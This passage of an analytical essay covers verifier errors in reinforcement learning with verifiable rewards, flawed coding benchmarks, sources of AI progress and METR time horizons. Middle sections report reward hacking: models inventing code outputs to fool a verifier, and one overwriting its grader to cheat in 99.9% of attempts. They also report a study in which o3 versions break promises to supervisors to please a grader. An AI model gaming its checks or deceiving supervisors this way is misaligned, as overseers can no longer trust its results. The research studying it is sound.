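| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 2.5 times | 7 times | 77% |

The reward model rejects more than twice as many correct answers as the judge, but it is far more useful on hard problems. These projections assume that error rates stay the same as problems get harder, which may not be true.

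More attempts cannot fix this, because if a search stops at the first accepted answer, that answer's chance of being correct is the share above, however long the search runs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calls this a fundamental ceiling for any verifier with false positives, and suggests that it also limits the training data a weak model can produce by filtering its own answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. For many problems the correct answer was rare, so picking the most common answer missed it. A verifier would help most on those problems, but it would also have to be strictest there, because so few of the answers are correct.

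A sound proof checker avoids the difficulty because *f* is zero. If it accepts one proof in a million attempts, that proof is valid. But the checker only guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, and somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that produced 4,833 findings across five formal benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. In a system that translated answers into formal language before proving them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct.

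### Training tolerates a lot of random error

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the open model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. They graded it on 90 other problems with the correct tests. Training with uncorrupted results raised its score from 49% to about 89%. When they inverted every result in 20% of the groups of attempts, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the score from clean training. It was two points lower than with clean training at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. With so few problems and runs, the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

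Inverting a whole group is a fairly mild kind of error, though. It reverses every advantage in the group, so that group's update points exactly the wrong way, but the other 80% of groups outweigh the inverted ones. Errors within a group distort the comparison between attempts. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of only 10% of individual attempts, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, and corrupting 10% of individual test results lowered it to 0.854.

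They also replaced the tests with a language model that judged whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Even the smaller judge produced about half the improvement that real tests did, although each figure comes from a single run.

These results count against the strongest version of the claim. Feedback that is wrong one time in five can be nearly as good as perfect feedback, and improving an already decent verifier often brings little. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics verifier that was far more accurate than the standard one but raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. In another study, adding a model to check the rule-based verifier's decisions raised the score by 2.3 points but made training take 25.7% longer. Where verifiers are already good, something else probably limits progress.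 Feedback quality could still explain the gap between fields, because a test suite and a vague opinion differ much more in quality than two good verifiers do.

Some models also tolerate more error than others. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models tolerated 70% corrupted labels in mathematics and science but got worse on graph problems when 50% of labels were corrupted. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the literature may make RLVR look more robust than it is.

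Unlike a randomly flipped reward, a wrong answer key produces the same grading error every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a dataset that earlier work had treated as entirely wrong and found that at least 16% of its answers were correct. They removed the problems with correct answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769. The model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on clean data, about the same score as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

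The wrong answers came from the model itself, so training rewarded mistakes it already tended to make. Even so, performance declined gradually, falling 1.5 points on average when 10% of the answers were wrong. When half the answers were wrong, five newer algorithms did about as well as plain GRPO, which supports the view that better algorithms do not easily make up for bad data.

Zhu and Kang then tested the effect of real human errors. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the uncorrected examples led to 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

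Researchers who know a verifier's error rates can replace each reward *r* with (*r* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*), where *t* and *f* are the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and incorrect answers. The result equals the true reward on average, but the correction magnifies the noise as much as the signal, so it does not reduce the number of attempts needed. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the rates from a small labelled sample and assumes that they depend only on whether an answer is correct. Answer keys that repeat a model's own mistakes break that assumption, and Gupta and Joshi report that a correction of this type failed on such keys even with the true error rates.

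### Why random rewards sometimes worked

If a verifier hands out rewards at random, *t* equals *f* and a model should learn nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found an exception. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different reward rules and measured the gain on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
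| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin flip decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave the Qwen model nearly three quarters of the benefit of correct rewards, which, taken alone, seems to count heavily against the feedback explanation. But the effect mostly did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models stayed flat or got worse with random rewards. Even for the Qwen model, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. The weaker rewards changed its score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

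Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python-like code while working on a problem, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. If the accuracy of each style had stayed fixed, a complete switch to code would have added only about 12 points, so the switch cannot explain the whole gain.

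Random rewards can strengthen a model's habits because of clipping, according to the 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*. Clipping is GRPO's limit on how far one update can shift a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the old probability, so with a 20% limit, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a token at 0.01 can only rise to 0.012. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to do, even when the rewards carry no information.

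Other researchers think the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%, according to Gupta and Joshi. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested correct, random and inverted rewards on fresh problems and found that only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers in the model that seem to switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

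Contamination may not explain everything either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains in some models outside the Qwen family and argues that the clipping effect is too small to produce learning by itself. It attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model and to changes in the variety of its answers. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two types of logic puzzle, although that model almost never wrote code.

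Researchers still dispute the mechanism, but in all of these accounts what the model learned in pretraining plays a large role. This is evidence that those particular gains came from data rather than feedback. A rising score after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the reward was any good, unless researchers compare that reward with a random one on a benchmark newer than the model.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

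With random errors, *f* is fixed, so a model can raise its average reward *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p* only by solving more problems. But many real errors are systematic, meaning they depend on some feature of the answer. If the model can produce that feature, it can also raise its reward by raising *f*. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well with the verifier without doing the task. It increases reward most on hard problems, where most attempts would otherwise get no reward.

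Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied verifier errors by training two small models for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They knew the true answers, so they could plant errors in the verifier. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other filled its answers with repeated words that the language detector misclassified.

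Systematic false positives did much more harm. In one experiment the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly everything, so the attempts in a group no longer differed in score and learning stalled.

In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% with a clean verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". The word "Certainly" did little harm by itself, since the model put it before its ordinary working. To earn the reward for "python", the model wrote code it could not run and then made up the result.

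Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mostly on how often the trigger appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer false positives at the start than accepting them on both sides, but the models ended up worse.

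Occasional accurate feedback helped. With a perfect verifier on every tenth step, progress that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

The same thing happens with verifiers that nobody sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which a language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened as if reasoning would follow. Eventually 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another case, a model that could overwrite the program grading it ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

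Not every loophole leads to this. One set of weak programming tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on other problems didn't suffer, and the errors didn't grow over 800 steps. Training reinforces a loophole only if the model comes across it often enough.

A model that reasons about its grader may not need luck to find an error in the feedback. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to aim to satisfy the grader instead of doing what developers or users want. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these aims, because a good grader rewards what people want.

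Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on questions of programming style. The models' behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they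 had not just become more responsive to the documents in general.

Højmark and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The original model shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. If the trend holds more widely, the same flaw in a verifier will do more harm as reinforcement learning continues, because models will get better at working out what the verifier accepts.

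### Faulty benchmarks

Errors in a benchmark distort people's judgment of models rather than the models' training. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, contains 500 real software problems. A model is given a description of the problem and the code, and its solution must pass hidden tests. Expert engineers selected the problems from a set of 1,699 to avoid unfair ones.

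OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name that the description never mentioned.
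- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved every other problem would score 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so nearly all the remaining room for improvement was in problems that a model could not pass on merit. Judged by the scores, progress in programming would have seemed to slow even if models were improving as fast as before.

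A model could still pass some of the flawed problems if it had memorized them. The problems came from public code, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some descriptions or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them had tests that required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

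This can lead researchers to keep the wrong methods. Suppose one change to training lets a model solve 2% more of the 418 sound problems, which adds about 1.7 points to its score. Another change only adds old release notes to the training data, and the model solves 15 more of the flawed problems, which adds 3 points. A researcher who trusts the benchmark will choose the second change. Adding more problems of the same kind would reduce the random error but not this bias.

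OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score on 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that 27.4% of the problems were broken according to an automated process with human supervision, and 34.1% according to a separate review by engineers. If about 30% are broken, a model could score only about 70% by solving the sound ones, so the leading model must have passed some broken ones. Some of the broken problems had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

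OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and warned that such flaws can distort both research priorities and decisions about safety. It also said the flaws are now much easier to find with AI agents, which can run the tests, read the surrounding code and study how earlier attempts failed. The engineers still found weak tests in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, while the agents found them in 4.1%.

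## How much past progress came from data rather than algorithms or compute?

Between 2019 and 2025, developers trained language models on better text, with better methods, and on far more chips. All three changed together, so the scores of finished models cannot show which mattered most. Researchers usually try to estimate how much each contributed by converting each improvement into an equivalent amount of computing power.

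### Measuring progress in units of compute

If an old training method needs compute *C* to reach a certain score and a new one needs only *C*/*f*, the new method's compute efficiency gain is *f*. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute, *f*(*C*), because it may be much larger in a large training run than in a small one.

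Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from lists of released models. Researchers record each model's compute and score, then credit "algorithms" with any improvement that compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after counting inputs. Here, the remainder includes better data and any errors in the compute figures, which companies often keep secret. According to Epoch AI, estimates for pretraining range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Epoch's Anson Ho puts the gain for all training at about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

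The effect of data is hard to measure, even in an experiment that changes nothing else. Researchers normally compare methods by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. But if two models are trained on different text, the one whose training text is more like the test text has an advantage in loss, even if it is no more capable. Comparisons of data therefore need benchmarks, which are noisier and can also favour one kind of text.

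Some improvements belong in more than one category. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. That reduction could count as better data, a better method, or reuse of the compute that went into BERT.

### Patel and Han's experiment

The 12.0-fold gain from data and 3.7-fold gain from model improvements come from an experiment that Dwarkesh Patel and Han published on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public collection of training text.

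The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in network design, the rule for updating the weights, and similar details. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses much more sophisticated filtering, such as training a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model.

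Patel and Han then trained models from scratch on combinations of the two:

1. They set five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations.
2. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the best, since a larger model can read less text for the same compute.
3. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions.
4. They found the smallest budget at which a newer recipe or collection matched the 2019 version's score. The ratio of the two budgets is the gain.

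At the largest budget, the 2025 text needed a twelfth as much compute as the 2019 text, and the 2025 recipe needed a little over a quarter as much as the 2019 recipe.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at one budget and found that a data effect plus a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the gains overlap a good deal in compute terms. Multiplying them would give about 44-fold, while the measured gain from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

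The split therefore depends on which change is counted first. If data comes first, it accounts for a 12-fold gain and the newer recipe adds another 1.25-fold, so data's share is about 92% on a logarithmic scale. If the recipe comes first, it accounts for 3.7-fold and data adds another fourfold, which lowers data's share to about 52%. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an earlier study of image recognition, handled this kind of problem with Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order. Applying this method to Patel and Han's figures gives data a share of about 72%. This estimate is rough, and Patel and Han warn that their error bars understate the uncertainty about the recipes because they could tune each one only to a limited extent.

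The experiment may also overstate the contribution of data because of its small scale. A small model has little capacity, so using any of it on junk does more harm. A large model can absorb mediocre text without much harm, and aggressive filtering may leave so little text that the model has to reread it dozens of times, which works worse than reading a larger, lower-quality collection once. Patel and Han also think that the main contribution of model research was to make large training runs possible. Many innovations keep training from becoming unstable or running out of memory on huge clusters, and they provide almost no benefit in a run too small to have those problems.

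The measured gains also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, which has 22 sources, including medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that those sources do little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different numbers. Also, if developers tuned the later collections' filters on benchmarks like those in OLMES, part of the 12-fold gain is just a closer fit to the test.

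Other limitations could make the estimate for data too low. Most of the collections are selections from the same web scrape, so the experiment leaves out synthetic text, solutions by paid experts and everything else developers have added since. It also leaves out whatever the leading companies keep private, and reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the last two years.

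The result is good evidence that between 2019 and 2025 better text selection improved small models at least as much as published changes to their design did, but it does not measure frontier progress. Feedback probably contributed to the gains from text selection, since researchers can repeatedly test and revise collections of text as well as methods.

### Gains that grow with scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To look for the sources of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components one at a time from a small transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older design that transformers replaced after 2017, the components reduced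 it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate reductions.

Most of the 22,000 was therefore missing at small scale. To see whether it appeared at larger scale, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. In both designs, loss falls as a power of compute:

*L*_old = *a* × *C*^(−α) and *L*_new = *b* × *C*^(−β)

Here *L* is the loss above the minimum that any model could reach, and *a*, *b*, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to their results. Setting the new design's loss at compute *C*/*f* equal to the old design's loss at *C* gives

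*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) × *C*^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, *C* drops out and the gain is the same at every scale, but if β is larger, the gain grows with scale. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage in these experiments rose from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, so thirty times the compute made the gain about four times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, and everything else they tested or estimated gives 2.6-fold. "Chinchilla rebalancing", the discovery that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, adds another 3.7-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The team suggests that data selection might explain part of the remaining gap, along with improved tokenizers,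 smaller innovations and errors in the curves.

The apparent contradiction with Patel and Han arises because the two studies mostly cover different changes. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and they chose the best model size at every budget, which removes the Chinchilla gain. Since this leaves out both of the large gains, we would expect a modest figure for model improvements from Gundlach and colleagues' results. It is also odd to call the Chinchilla gain algorithmic, since developers changed the amount of data per model.

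The extrapolation is weak because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure for 2023 depends on the curves staying straight over a range more than a hundred thousand times as large. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had reported negligible changes in the exponents, based on published models rather than experiments. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, but acknowledge that newer ones such as UltraFineWeb could matter more.

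If gains from better algorithms do grow with scale, past progress can't be cleanly divided between algorithms and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case, in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *A* at 100 and *T* at 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, but raising *T* to 100 increases capability to 10,000. An observer would see efficiency improve as budgets grew, even if nobody invented anything. The paper adds that researchers may also have developed algorithms that suit large scale because companies were scaling up.

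The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. A mixture-of-experts transformer uses only part of its network for each token. As compute budgets rise, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold.

Epoch AI concludes that better data and scale-dependent algorithms both matter, but that neither quite accounts for the speed of progress. It favors data as the explanation for the year before February 2026, when models improved a great deal without much growth in training compute. It also notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. This spending shows what the companies believe is worth buying, which is weaker evidence than an experiment but does cover the frontier. *Most Algorithmic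 Progress is Data Progress* makes a stronger case for data. It treats RLVR and mid-training as the main algorithmic advances of recent years, and most other changes to models as far less important than better data.

### Sample efficiency and fast followers

In June 2026, Patel made a broader case for data, citing the low sample efficiency of AI models and how quickly other companies catch up with the leaders.

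If a model needs an enormous number of examples to learn each skill, it can improve at a job only as fast as somebody supplies them. Spending on expert solutions and practice tasks then improves the model more than spending the same amount on refining the network. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months, and with less training compute. That would be surprising if the leaders owed their position to secret algorithms, because a company without those secrets should stay behind until it rediscovered them. Data could explain the quick catch-up, because a follower can buy similar material or train on the outputs of the leader's model.

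I find the second part less convincing than the first, because algorithms spread quickly too.

DeepSeek published its method for R1, and other groups were soon reproducing and improving it. Methods also spread when staff change employers and when a rival's success reveals which approach is worth trying. Epoch AI notes that innovations many companies can copy would produce the same pattern of quick catching up. Training on a leader's outputs shows that an ability is easy to copy, but it doesn't show how hard the ability was to create.

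Another reply to the argument from sample efficiency is that better learning algorithms would need less data. Forethought defines software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. This reply is a good objection to forecasts that data must limit AI forever, particularly once models surpass the experts who supply the data. It is a weaker objection to Patel's account of the past, because developers had to work with the algorithms they had.

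Low sample efficiency matters less the more skills carry over between tasks, because fewer jobs then need their own supply of examples. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra describes a future where models become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or practice environment, but at little else. Millidge considers this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalization.

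### OpenAI's pretraining losses

In November 2026 OpenAI released unusually direct evidence about the role of pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's base models, meaning the models as they stand before reinforcement learning. The measure is log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

*N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the correct token at position *i*. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

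*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The models were tested on OpenAI's own code, which they had not seen in training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and at a rate of about 17% a year in the second. The steeper line covers less than a year, so a few models determine its slope.

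There was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. During the same period, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a broad index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast as before. Although the index covers every company and the loss figures cover only OpenAI, the contrast suggests that pretraining compute was not responsible for most of the improvement in those years.

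Some of the flatness may come from how OpenAI measured loss. Loss is an average per token, and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If the new system cuts a file into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, for example, a model that predicts the whole file just as well as before would have a loss of 0.56 instead of 0.50. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the change could hide real progress after GPT-4, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026. Toby Ord has raised a more general worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

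In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the steep fall than AI having begun to speed up AI research. By gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model that its co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once it could scale up pretraining, OpenAI could also use computing power that had been sitting idle for lack of a way to exploit it, and several larger models followed within months. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but argues that it should be the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

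If delayed scaling explains the progress in 2026, compute deserves much of the credit, together with the research that made it usable, but the published chart can't show how much. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If all the models then fell on one smooth curve, compute alone could explain the losses, but if the newer ones fell below it, better data or methods must have helped. Even that chart couldn't separate data from methods, since putting more code into the training text would also lower the loss on code.

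### What reinforcement learning added

Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The comparison largely controls for differences in pretraining, and Lorica attributes much of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would not restrict that source of progress.

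Those 22 points can't be attributed to feedback alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, its previous reasoning model. o3 also uses more compute on each answer, because it writes out long reasoning first. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

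Feedback and compute can also substitute for each other. If a verifier's errors are random and the pass rate is one half, ten attempts marked by a verifier that is right 66% of the time give about as much evidence as one attempt marked by a perfect verifier. A company could therefore reach the same score with better checking or with more compute, and readers couldn't tell which it had used from the score alone. Separating the two effects at the frontier would take a pair of models that differ in verifier or in compute, but not both.

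Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of capability and found no acceleration in one, which is based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If extra compute had improved everything equally, progress on WeirdML V2 should have sped up too. Epoch AI offers the lack of relevant practice only as a possible explanation.

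### What sets the speed and the ceiling

The most detailed public evidence on compute in reinforcement learning comes from the same study that compared o1 and o3. Khatri and colleagues, from Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on it, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They found that the pass rate *R* follows an S-shaped curve as compute *C* grows:

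*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

- *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- *A* is the ceiling, the pass rate that training approaches however long it continues.
- *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

When *B* is 2, close to the value for the team's best recipe, the model achieves half its total gain at *C*_mid, 90% at three times that compute and 99% at ten times. Another tenfold increase could then add at most 1% of the gain. For pretraining, researchers usually fit a power law instead, where each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss above its minimum by the same proportion.

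Some changes raised the ceiling, and others mainly helped the model reach it sooner:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different formula for the weight updates | Higher ceiling than with DAPO's formula |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | Slower at first, then a higher ceiling |
| More questions per training step | Slower at first, then a higher ceiling |
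| A much larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Writing new attempts while training continues | Similar ceiling, reached faster |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little difference |

The first two rows are evidence that algorithms matter. With the same problems and verifier, correcting small arithmetic mismatches between the program that generated the attempts and the program that adjusted the weights raised the performance ceiling by nine percentage points. Individual details mattered less in the team's final recipe, where removing any one component mostly affected speed.

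Methods that did best with small compute budgets sometimes did worse than others with large ones, so a company that can run only short experiments may keep the wrong method. To address this, the team fit the curve to the first part of a run and extrapolated. Predictions from the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely matched the second half.

The larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Pretraining therefore affects both how much a model can improve through reinforcement learning and how much compute that takes. It is less clear whether the best current models still need better pretraining to keep improving. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that existing base models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman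 AI researcher.

The formula holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data. Khatri and colleagues added compute by training repeatedly on the same roughly 53,000 problems, so their experiments don't show how far new or harder problems would raise the ceiling. They list the effect of training data as a topic for future scaling laws, along with richer rewards and verifiers that use more compute.

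## Does AI improve faster where answers can be checked?

If feedback drives progress, AI should have improved faster in fields where answers are easy to check. To test this, researchers need a measure of progress that also works in fields where answers are hard to check. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes the chart of these horizons as widely shared, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But most of the tasks behind the chart come from programming and related fields, and software scores them.

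### How METR measures task length

METR pays people to do the same tasks as the models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

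*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

- *P* is the probability that the model succeeds at a task.
- *t* is the time the task takes a person.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, because *P* is one half when *t* equals *h*.
- *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If *β* is 1, a model with a horizon of four hours succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The curve averages over tasks that can differ greatly. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

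The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a model can work on its own. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. The people METR times are also new to the project, so an experienced employee might finish one of the suite's two-hour tasks in much less time.

METR's first suite had 170 tasks. In early 2026 METR published a revised suite with 228, and the estimated speed of progress changed with it:

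| Period | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days, using old results for the earliest models |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. So even in programming, where a program can check the answers, the measured growth rate depends on which tasks the testers choose. A similar difference between two fields would be weak evidence that one was improving faster.

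### The update of November 2026

By early 2026 the suite was becoming too easy for the best models. Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the suite's hardest problems, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

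Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Faisal reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time.

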